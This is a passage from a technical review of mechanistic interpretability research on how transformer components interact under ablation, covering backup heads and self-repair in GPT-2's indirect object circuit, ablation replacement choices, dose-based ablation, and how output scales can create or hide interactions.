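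Interactions are rarer still in transformers that researchers build by hand. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. Because the correct circuit is known, researchers use compiled models to test methods for finding circuits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs in 99 of 129 Tracr programs. In the other 30, INT was still zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

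Tracr stores each variable in its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, and each operation uses only the variables that the program specifies. INT can therefore be nonzero only if an operation combines the patched variable with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example when it compares two counts. So a method that ranks components by single effects can do well on Tracr benchmarks and still fail on a trained language model.

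### Components in different layers

The parallelogram depends on B's output staying the same when A is ablated. This is true for two heads in the same layer. If A comes before B, ablating A changes B's input, so ablating B as well removes a different amount from the residual stream.

Khemais starts from the prediction that ablating a component removes exactly what it contributed in the intact run and changes nothing else. The error of this prediction is exactly the sum of the errors from ablating each layer's components alone, plus a cross-layer remainder. When the ablated components lie in two layers, the remainder is −I, with each layer's ablated components treated as one group.

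Khemais also writes the remainder as an integral. Let G(s, t) be the output when the earlier ablation has strength s and the later one strength t, with 0 for intact and 1 for complete. Then

−I = G(1,1) − G(1,0) − G(0,1) + G(0,0) = ∫∫ ∂²G/∂s∂t ds dt

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The mixed derivative is the rate at which strengthening one ablation changes the effect of the other, and the integral adds this up over all combinations of strengths.

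Khemais concludes that no simple rule should predict the sign of I from the two single effects. In this account, the interaction depends, to leading order, on how much of A's removed output reaches B and how sensitive B's contribution is to that change. When nonlinear steps follow B, they add a term that the account omits, making a sign rule even less likely. In the normalisation example, that term is the entire interaction, because neither component responds to the other.

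Khemais measured the parts in five four-layer transformers trained on an artificial lookup task, using 18 sets of components that each spanned at least two layers. Over 1,440 measurements, the median size was 0.31 logits for the summed same-layer terms and 0.59 for the cross-layer remainder, but only 0.30 for the total error. The parts often cancelled. In one set of two heads in different layers, the median same-layer sum was 3.85 and the median total was 0.11. A simple prediction can therefore be nearly right even when the interaction between layers is large.

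The evidence from a real language model is more limited. Khemais took five pairs of IOI prompts, each with its own two names, and searched Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for up to six heads or MLPs that together carried the difference between the prompts. Patching these sites recovered at least 96% of the difference on four pairs and 67% on the fifth. Setting the sites to zero reduced the gap between the two prompts to 17–40% of its original size on four pairs, but only to 76% on the Anna and Mike pair.

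Three of the five circuits contained both a head and an MLP, so only these gave an interaction between the two kinds of component. Its size was 33%, 12% and 7% of the summed single effects. In the 7% case, both single effects were positive and I was −0.117. Each figure comes from one pair of prompts and zero ablation, so the experiment shows that distant components can interact in a pretrained model but gives little evidence of how strongly they usually do.

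We cannot yet replace the experiment with a limit calculated from the weights. Khemais derives such limits for single steps, and none failed in testing. But the limit for an MLP with its normalisation was 650 to 2,400 times larger than the largest curvature found, and the weights-only limit for attention was typically more than 100,000 times too large. Multiplying such limits over several layers would make them useless.

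### What each replacement changes

A displacement is the difference between a component's normal activity and whatever replaces it, so the interaction I depends partly on the choice of replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements and add their own, a constant trained to do as little damage as possible.

| Ablation | Replacement | What the displacement contains |
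|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The whole activity, including its constant part |
| Mean | Average over many prompts | This prompt's departure from the average |
| Resample | Activity from a random prompt | The difference between two random prompts |
| Counterfactual | Activity from a matched prompt | Only what differs between the matched prompts |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | A departure in directions that matter least |

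Let V be the variance of a component's activity (its average squared distance from its mean) and m the length of the mean. The average squared length of the displacement is V under mean ablation, 2V under resampling, and V + m² under zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore moves the activity of a component with a large constant output a long way, even if the component carries little information about the prompt.

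Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, in which the replacement supplies false information. This false information can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components and produce activity unlike anything in training. Replacing a component's activity with zero, its mean or an optimal constant deletes the same information, because no constant depends on the prompt. If zero or mean ablation does more damage than the optimal constant, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing.

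Li and Janson measured damage on the IOI task in GPT-2 small as the change in the model's predictions, averaged over prompts. For the median head or MLP, the optimal constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Counterfactual ablation did only slightly more damage than optimal ablation, and their component rankings were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 between zero and counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson did not measure interactions between pairs of components, but if spoofing can cause most of a single effect, it can also cause most of an interaction.

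The normalisation example shows how much the choice can matter. Every row below uses the same network, with an intact output of 0.80.

| Value that replaces each component's 2 | One replaced | Both replaced | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0.555 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 (a typical average) | 0.759 | 0.707 | 0.01 |
| −2 (a prompt with the opposite answer) | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |

The average replacement is so close to the normal value that the interaction almost disappears. Replacing with −2 produces the largest displacements of the three, but the curve bends in opposite directions below and above zero, and the effects of the two bends cancel. A researcher who used only one of these replacements could report a strong interaction or none, depending on which one they chose.

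In counterfactual ablation, the choice of prompts also determines which properties the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that handle the person but misses those that detect a political leader or predict a country name, because their activity is about the same on both prompts. Their displacement is therefore close to zero, as is any interaction that involves them. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer corrupted prompts to zeros and means, partly because corrupted prompts tend to keep the model closer to its normal activity.

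In optimal ablation with two sites, the best constant for A depends on whether B is ablated too. Refitting both constants for the joint run can only reduce the joint damage, and so can only lower I. But A then has one replacement when it is ablated alone and another when it is ablated with B, so the interaction no longer measures how B's loss changes the effect of a fixed intervention on A. Keeping the constants from the single ablations holds the intervention fixed, though the joint ablation is then no longer optimal.

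### Two ablations and normal activity

Two ablations can shift the model's activity further from normal than one. If the two displacements are equally long and point in the same direction, the joint displacement is twice as long as either. If they are perpendicular, it is about 1.4 times as long. If later layers still work after a small shift but fail after a larger one, ablating both sites does more damage than the sum of the separate ablations, and I is positive even if A and B have unrelated functions.

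The opposite can also happen. If A and B normally vary together, replacing only one creates a mismatch that no real prompt would produce, and replacing both can remove it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes such a case inside a single MLP. One direction in the MLP's activity differs between two prompts by an amount d but has no effect on later computation. A second, dormant direction could change the output but has the same value on both prompts.

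If a researcher patches along the diagonal between these directions, the dormant one moves by d/2 and the output changes, although the MLP normally contributes almost nothing. Patching along the perpendicular diagonal moves the dormant direction by −d/2, and patching along both moves it by d/2 − d/2 = 0. The two single effects are equal and opposite, the joint effect is zero, and I is also zero if the later steps are linear. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. It appeared to encode the position of a name, but it was in an MLP layer that hardly contributes to the behaviour. In a case like this, the single effects are misleading and the joint run is the natural one, because it leaves the dormant direction unchanged.

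### One donor prompt or two

When replacement activity comes from other prompts, the researcher has to decide whether A and B take it from the same prompt. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used both designs in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. Joint resampling takes the activity of every selected head from one donor prompt. Independent resampling gives each head its own donor prompt, which destroys any relation between the heads' activities.

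The single ablations have the same average effect in both designs, so the two values of I can differ only because of the joint run. Suppose A and B both carry the same name, which is one of two equally likely names, and a later component outputs 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. The intact output is 1. If the activity at just one site is replaced with activity from a random prompt, A and B still agree half the time.

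| Donors in the joint run | A replaced | B replaced | Both replaced | Joint effect | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A separate prompt for each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When the replacement activity for A and B comes from the same donor prompt, they carry another prompt's name but still agree, so the joint ablation does no damage. When it comes from two separate donors, they agree only by chance. Comparing the two designs tests whether later components depend on the match between A and B. If the output were a sum of one function of A and another of B, both designs would give the same average.

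Using a shared donor is the natural way to extend ordinary noising to two sites. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for their IOI pairs, taking both heads' activity from the same corrupted prompt. A shared donor does not make the whole network consistent, because every component that bypasses the two sites still carries information from the clean prompt.

### Controls for a two-site experiment

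An interaction of 0.2 logits is hard to judge without knowing the typical size for other pairs in the same model, so one control is to measure many random pairs. Li and colleagues did something similar for groups of heads in Pythia-410M. They chose eight heads for their effect on prompts made of repeated symbols, then ablated them on a separate task, where the model had to judge which of two states had more reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

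Control pairs for an interaction should match the pair under study both in layer and in how much damage each head causes when ablated alone. Layer matters because an early pair has more nonlinear steps after it, and because a wider gap between the two heads leaves more components in between that can respond. Individual damage matters because ablating most random heads has little effect, so their interactions would be small however the heads were connected. Li and colleagues come closer to matching both in another set of controls, which replaces each chosen head with one from the same layer that writes a similar amount to the stream. This roughly matches the lengths of the displacements, though not the damage. Good matches may be scarce, because few heads in a model cause much damage when ablated alone.

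A second control is graded ablation, which moves each component a fraction t of the way to its replacement. If the network's response curves gently, the single effects grow roughly with t and the interaction grows roughly with t². In the normalisation example, removing half of each component gives an interaction of 0.06, about a fifth of the full 0.31, where constant curvature would give a quarter. An interaction that stays near zero and then jumps as t increases suggests a threshold, or a model that breaks down once its activity is far enough from normal. The two DNABERT-2 rows described earlier fit this pattern, since their interaction nearly vanished under partial suppression. A smooth curve does not rule out a backup, because a backup may respond in proportion to the damage.

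The third control is to repeat the experiment with another replacement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small on the year task. They corrupted each prompt by changing the last two digits of the starting year to 01. In one run, they replaced each MLP's output with its average over the corrupted prompts. In the other, they replaced it with the MLP's output on the corrupted version of the same prompt. The table gives I with 95% confidence intervals over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

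| Pair | Mean ablation | Matched corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 0 and MLP 1 | −0.286 ± 0.018 | −0.282 ± 0.014 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 2 | −0.391 ± 0.021 | −0.429 ± 0.017 |
| MLP 0 and MLP 3 | −0.361 ± 0.015 | −0.394 ± 0.011 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 2 | +0.216 ± 0.013 | +0.194 ± 0.011 |
| MLP 1 and MLP 3 | −0.039 ± 0.011 | −0.057 ± 0.008 |
| MLP 2 and MLP 3 | +0.134 ± 0.013 | +0.087 ± 0.010 |

All six interactions keep the same sign under both replacements. Earlier work described these MLPs as a chain in which most rely on the ones before them, and the four negative values fit that description. The two positive values suggest that MLP 2 partly compensates for the loss of MLP 1 or MLP 3. The sizes are less stable than the signs. The interaction between MLPs 2 and 3 falls by about a third, well outside the confidence intervals. Both replacements come from the same set of corrupted prompts, so this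 is a fairly mild test. Zero ablation, or corrupted prompts of another kind, would change the displacements more.

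## Backup heads and compensation in the indirect object circuit

The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small is the best-studied case of components that interact under ablation. It contains shared paths, backup heads and heads that push the model away from the right answer. It is also central to a dispute over whether a backup head switches on only after the main heads are ablated or was already responding to them beforehand.

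### The heads that choose a name

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a three-step procedure: find the names in the text, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition. Induction heads, which take input from previous token heads, send a similar signal. Four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, here the repeated name) carry this information to the end of the text. There it makes the name mover heads attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

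To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues patched only the direct path from each head to the logits. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most to the right answer. On average, they gave the right name an attention weight of 0.59, and they generally copy whichever name they attend to. In a simulation where a name mover attended fully to a name, that name was among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way but lower those names' scores. Wang and colleagues call these heads negative name movers and speculate that they make the model's mistakes less confident.

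Researchers found the backup heads only when they knocked out all three name movers together and looked at what the remaining heads wrote to the output. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, eight heads then had a direct effect on the logit difference above a 2% threshold, but only four of them behaved much like name movers. The label "backup name mover" therefore covers heads with different jobs, grouped together because each passed the threshold after the knockout.

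### Self-repair outside the IOI task

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, and named it the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. When they ablated whole layers on prompts about facts, later layers compensated for part of the lost effect. Some of this compensation came from late MLPs that normally erase part of what earlier layers write, and that erased less because the ablation left less to erase.

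McDougall and colleagues (2023) traced a similar mechanism to a single head, the negative name mover 10.7. If the model is about to predict a token that already occurred in the text, this head lowers the token's score, a behavior they call copy suppression. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary", so head 10.7 suppresses it less. Part of the compensation on the IOI task is therefore a side effect of copy suppression.

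Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the study of self-repair from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as the amount its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later components. If no later component responds, ablating the head should lower the logit by about that amount. Self-repair is the part of this expected drop that does not occur. For example, if ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

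Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several model families, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, they measured the results over a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

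They identified two contributors. One is the final normalisation, which may account for about 30% of the repair of direct effects. Suppose that a head in the last layer can affect only the final residual stream. If S and S′ are the normalisation factors before and after the ablation, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so S/S′ is above 1 and the remaining logit is scaled up. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when it was set to zero. Even a ratio of 1.02 can offset more than half the expected loss. If the right token's logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21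 instead of −0.5.

The same formula gives a smaller repair for a logit difference, because normalisation rescales only the gap between the two tokens. With a gap of 3.56, the average on the IOI task, the change would be 0.07 − 0.51 = −0.44. Findings about self-repair of single logits therefore may not carry over to experiments that measure logit differences.

Rushing and Nanda also attribute part of the compensation to a small set of MLP neurons that perform the erasure described by McGrath and colleagues. The neurons that matter differ from prompt to prompt. When the head they normally oppose is ablated, they erase less, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure.

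All of these measurements come from ablating one site, so they show how much of the loss the rest of the model compensated for, but not which components did so. A double ablation can test whether a particular component was responsible.

### Removing the name movers with their backups

Gong and colleagues set the outputs of attention heads to zero, individually and in groups, on four samples of 96 prompts built from one sentence template. In the intact model, the logit for the correct name was 2.57 higher than the logit for the incorrect name.

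| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint − sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | −0.07 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | +0.63 |

Within each group, the effects of ablating individual heads nearly add up to the joint effect. The joint effect exceeds the sum only when we ablate both groups. If we treat the name movers as one site and the backups as another, the interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The effects of ablating a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive.

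Removing the three name movers causes a loss of only 0.28, but it rearranges the circuit much more than this small loss suggests. Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group contributes directly to the logit difference.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

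The backups replace less than half of what the name movers wrote. Heads outside the backup list contribute slightly more than the backups do, because they go from writing against the right name to writing in favor of it. The negative name movers are probably the source of this change, since they write strongly against the right name in the intact model, and copy suppression predicts that they will do so less once the name movers are ablated.

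To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across the four samples. The backups' change in output therefore accounts for 0.57 of the 0.72 interaction. The remaining 0.15 comes from everything else, such as later steps combining two fixed signals nonlinearly.

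Normalisation explains only a small part of the growth in the backup heads' effect on the output distribution. When the researchers held every normalisation denominator at its value from the intact run, the backups kept 81% of that growth, while the average growth for other heads went from about zero to clearly negative.

The backups also compensate for one another. Ablating a single backup causes an average drop of 0.046 in the intact model and 0.102 once the name movers are gone. Removing all eight backups from a model without name movers causes a drop of 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02, which is 0.20 more than the 0.82 obtained by adding their individual effects. With the name movers in place, the effects of the same eight heads were slightly subadditive. Pairing the name movers with one backup at a time would therefore reveal interactions totalling about 0.45 and miss the other 0.27.

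### Shared paths and harmful heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between individual heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. To ablate a head, they replaced its activity with its activity on a matching sentence that had three unrelated names.

The clearest result comes from the steps before the name movers, where 36 pairs combine one S-inhibition head with one of the nine duplicate token, induction or previous token heads that supply it. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. We would expect this from a shared path, because an S-inhibition head has less to pass on when a head that detects the repetition is missing.

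The S-inhibition heads also interact with the two negative name movers, but all eight of these interactions are positive. Ablating head 10.7 improves the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but by only 0.62 when S-inhibition head 8.6 is also ablated, so I is about +0.63. For head 11.10, the improvement falls from 0.83 to 0.41. Neither head is a backup for 8.6. The heads probably form a chain in which 8.6 helps direct the negative name movers to the right name, so they suppress that name less when 8.6 is ablated.

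A chain can therefore be superadditive if its last head harms performance. In both chains, ablating the earlier head weakens the later one, which moves the later head's ablation effect towards zero. This makes I negative if the later head helps, because its effect falls from a positive value, and positive if the later head harms, because its effect rises from a negative value. So we need to know the signs of the single effects to interpret the sign of an interaction.

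Replacing the activity of the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the activity of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation lowered it less on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. The interaction between the two groups was −2.52.

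Here one loss offsets another across the whole model. The heads outside the circuit help a little while the circuit works, but favour the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, when it is ablated. Ablating only the circuit causes a loss of 4.75, more than removing every head, so a researcher who ran only that test might conclude that the circuit accounts for more than the entire behaviour. Part of that loss comes from the change in the intact heads.

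### Which backups respond to the name movers

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ablated the three name movers as a group and measured how the effects of individual backups changed. The effects of three of the four backups that behave like name movers (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) hardly changed, with interactions of at most 0.02 in size. Among the other backups, the effect of ablating head 10.2 rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and those of heads 10.6 and 11.9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07. Head 11.2 went from harming task performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, a change of 0.60.

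This could be consistent with the strong group interaction that Gong and colleagues found, because that result is a total over eight heads and a few of them could supply most of it. The four changes listed here add up to 1.03, more than half of it from head 11.2. In both experiments, the name movers and the backups are superadditive as groups, but the results still conflict over how many of the eight heads are really backups.

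One possible reason is that the three unresponsive heads may matter only when other backups are missing too. Gong and colleagues' figures show that some compensation among the backups works this way. A test that removes the name movers and only one backup leaves the other seven backups able to respond.

The choice of measure could also matter. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads by their direct effect on the output, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect of ablating a head, which includes how later heads respond. Head 10.10 could write "Mary" more strongly after the name movers are ablated and still have the same total effect, if head 11.10 in the next layer suppressed the extra signal. Conditional co-ablation, the ranking method of Gong and colleagues, uses a third measure, the change in the whole output distribution. For every backup, less than 1% of that change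 (in squared size) lies along the difference between the two names, so a head's effect on this measure can grow substantially while its effect on the logit difference stays the same.

The ablations also differed, with Gong and colleagues using zeros and Vaidyanathan and colleagues using activity from sentences with other names. This is probably not the main cause, because Gong and colleagues recovered the backups about equally well with zeros, means and randomly drawn activity. However, that check tested their ranking of heads, not effects on the logit difference. The prompts differed too, since one experiment used a single sentence template and the other used the original generator's 15. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we cannot say how much each contributes.

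### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue against the usual description of self-repair, in which components switch on after an ablation. In their account, some components always push against the main signal, like a counterweight, and removing the signal releases that push.

An ordinary ablation measures the response at only one level of damage, so it cannot distinguish a switch from a steady counterweight. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the damage continuously. They take two prompts with opposite answers, on which a component has activity a and a′. With m as the midpoint and Δ = a′ − a, they set the activity on the first prompt to

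a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the component no longer distinguishes the two answers, and −1 when it carries the signal for the opposite answer.

A replacement value v gives a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ, which depends on the prompt. Suppose that a component's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false one, and a researcher sets it to zero to remove the signal. This fails in both cases. On the true statement, the dose is −2, which overshoots the opposite signal. On the false statement, the dose is +2, which exaggerates the correct signal.

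Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average but still uneven. On the IOI task, the median dose was about zero for heads 9.6 and 9.9, but the dose for head 9.6 fell outside −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Uneven doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. This would be difficult to test on ordinary text, because defining a dose requires a paired passage with the opposite answer, and most passages don't have one.

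### The linear law

Ahmad and colleagues first damage a core, the one or two neurons that carry most of the signal, and then measure the contribution E of a later component r. This is the drop in the output measure when they swap r's activity for its value on the partner prompt, with the core held at the corresponding dose on both prompts. They claim that for doses between −1 and 1 the contribution follows a straight line:

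E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of a component's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the core's signal on and so contributes less as that signal weakens.

One neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how this can look like repair. On true statements, its fitted line has an own contribution of −1.78 and a slope of −1.16. The line predicts a contribution of −2.94 in the intact model (measured at −2.86), −1.78 with the core neutral, and −0.62 with the core reversed (measured at −0.50). The contribution counts against the right answer throughout this range, but neutralising the core weakens it by 1.16, which researchers would record as compensation in an ablation study.

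In the main experiment, four models from different families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) judged whether simple factual statements were true. The core in each model carried between 53% and 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers fitted a line for each of 81 later components that the core could influence, using doses of 1, 0 and −1. After correction for multiple tests, 68 components had a slope distinguishable from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. When the researchers then measured new doses of 0.5 and −0.5, the lines' median prediction error was 9% of the component's range. Components whose input weights align with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, which supports the idea that the coupling is built into the network.

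We can infer little about models in general from the ratio of counterweights to relays, because the researchers selected components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so almost any smooth curve would predict their responses well. A quadratic curve had about a sixth of the straight line's squared error, although the curvature was small. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses flatten and the law no longer holds.

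### The law on the IOI task

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small with 300 pairs of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts at each dose, swapping the two names. The core was heads 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads from the published circuit are in later layers, where this core can affect them. Seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. Head 11.10's response followed a curve, which became a straight line when the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

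The table sets their slopes beside the changes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured after ablating all three name movers.

| Head | Role | Change in ablation effect without name movers | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | Backup | +0.10 | −0.012 (not significant) |
| 11.9 | Backup | +0.07 | −0.018 |
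| 10.10 | Backup | At most 0.02 in size | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | Backup | At most 0.02 in size | −0.004 (not significant) |

The two experiments used different replacements and a different number of name movers, yet the same three heads rank highest in both columns, in the same order, and head 10.1 hardly responds in either. This agreement makes it more likely that the differences among the eight backups are real. Head 10.7 responds far more than any backup, which fits the large contribution that Gong and colleagues attribute to heads outside the backup list.

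The word "counterweight" suits some of these heads better than others. Head 10.7 opposes the right name in the intact model. But head 10.0, which also has a negative slope, is the third name mover and supports the right name. The backups also help slightly in the intact model, by 0.046 per head in Gong and colleagues' data. For heads that already help, a negative slope means they help more as the core weakens.

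The IOI test covers only ten heads in one model, and its core leaves out one of the three name movers. The results also depend somewhat on whether the fit includes the intact dose. Without it, two of the ten heads no longer have a significant slope, and one head that the core cannot reach appears to have one.

### Damaging two cores at once

Three of the four models in the true-or-false experiment have two core neurons. In those models, Ahmad and colleagues damaged each core neuron separately and then both together, and measured how far the later components shifted towards supporting the right verdict. This measures the interaction in the response of those components, not in the final output.

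In Mistral, damaging both core neurons at lower doses produced a larger response than the sum of the responses to damaging each one alone. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that when only one neuron is damaged, the other still carries part of the signal. At the highest dose, the joint response was smaller than the sum (1.52 versus 1.97).

They describe the excess at low doses as a general result for models with two cores, but their figures for Gemma do not show it.

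| Dose of both core neurons | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| −3 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| −5 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| −7 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1.29 | 0.89 |

The joint response in Gemma is below the sum at every dose, and the gap widens as the damage increases. Responses that level off would produce this pattern. Three of these four doses lie outside the range where the linear law applies, so they provide little evidence about the law.

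### What each account predicts for a double ablation

The linear law makes a direct prediction about the interaction between a core A and a later component B. Since I is the change in B's effect when A is damaged,

I = E(λ) − E(1) = −γ(1 − λ)

Removing A's signal gives I = −γ, and reversing it gives I = −2γ. A counterweight is therefore superadditive with the core, and a relay is subadditive. The match with I is exact only under Ahmad and colleagues' replacement rule, where the value that replaces B's activity also changes with the dose. An ordinary double ablation uses the same replacement for B throughout.

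The same interaction can arise if B switches on once damage to A passes a threshold, if B compensates in proportion to the damage, or if B counteracts A's effect and does so less as A is damaged. The invented figures below show the effect of ablating B at different levels of damage to A.

| Account of B | A intact | A half removed | A removed | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle backup that switches on late | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
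| Backup that responds in proportion | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| Opponent that relaxes in proportion | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Final normalisation only, with S/S′ = 1.02 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 | +0.02 |

Ablating B alone distinguishes an opponent from a backup, but freezing B at its intact activity does not, because freezing blocks B's response in all of the first three cases. The normalisation account is easier to exclude. The effect of head 11.2 changed sign, which rescaling alone cannot cause. The effect of head 10.2 grew sixfold, which would need a far larger change in scale than the ratios Rushing and Nanda describe.

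We need the middle column to distinguish a switch from a proportional response. Gong and colleagues provide some evidence by removing the name movers a quarter at a time. As they did so, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These nearly equal steps fit the linear law much better than a switch that stays off until the damage is severe, although they describe the backups as dormant.

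But the average response can be linear even when the responses to individual prompts are not. If each prompt had its own threshold, and the thresholds were spread evenly over the range of doses, the average would rise linearly even though the backup switched on abruptly for each prompt. Ahmad and colleagues also fitted averages over prompts, and the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda reported makes different thresholds plausible. Dose curves for individual prompts would test this directly. Another test would be to strengthen the name movers' signal beyond its normal level, which Ahmad and colleagues did not do. If the linear trend continues there, a proportional backup should begin to oppose the right name, while an idle backup's contribution should stay at zero.

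## How the output measure can create or hide an interaction

Two sites can be additive on one output measure and interact on another. Suppose that ablating A or B alone lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and ablating both lowers it by 3. Measured in logits, I is zero whatever the starting logit difference. If only two tokens compete, a logit difference of m gives the correct token a probability of 1/(1 + e^−m), so I measured in probability depends on the starting logit difference.

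| Intact logit difference | Intact probability | A or B ablated | Both ablated | I in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 | 0.500 | +0.18 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.182 | 0.047 | −0.18 |

The first row looks like a backup and the last like a shared path, although the two sites do the same thing in every row. Probability changes fastest when the logit difference is near zero and flattens out at both extremes. A confident model starts on the flat part of the curve, so it loses little probability from the first ablation and much more from the second. A model that starts with a logit difference of zero loses most from the first. Easy prompts can therefore look like a backup and hard prompts like a shared path, and the interaction can average to zero over an even mix of the two.

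### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades because they measure behaviour to learn about processes they cannot observe. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which the chance of recalling an item falls faster in one condition than in another. He drew four possible curves relating the quality of the stored information to the chance of recall. The difference in forgetting remained under two of the curves, disappeared under the third and reversed under the fourth.

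*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14, so the two gains are equal when measured in speed but not in travel time.

An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it zero. The example from the start of this topic, with outputs of 3.6, 3.1, 2.9 and 1.6, has an interaction of +0.8 in logits. Raising e to the power of each output gives the odds of the right token against the wrong one: 36.6, 22.2, 18.2 and 5.0. On that scale, the interaction is −1.2 and the joint effect is 31.6, so the pair is nearly additive, though slightly subadditive. The interaction is exactly zero on a scale that assigns 0 to the joint run, any positive scores x and y to the two single runs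 in their original order, and x + y to the intact run.

An order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction whenever each ablation's effect keeps its sign after the other site is ablated. If ablating A harms the intact model but helps a model that has lost B, no such change can make the two effects equal, so the interaction is nonremovable. When each ablation is harmful alone, this happens if ablating both sites does less harm than the more harmful single ablation. Of the readings discussed earlier, only "one loss offsets the other" meets this condition. Changing the scale can turn partial overlap, separate contributions and backup into one another.

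Backup head 11.2 in the indirect object circuit lowered the average logit difference in the intact model but raised it once the name movers were ablated. This interaction is nonremovable because no rescaling of the four averages can undo the change of sign. The effect of head 10.2 also grew but kept its sign, so a different scale could in principle remove that change.

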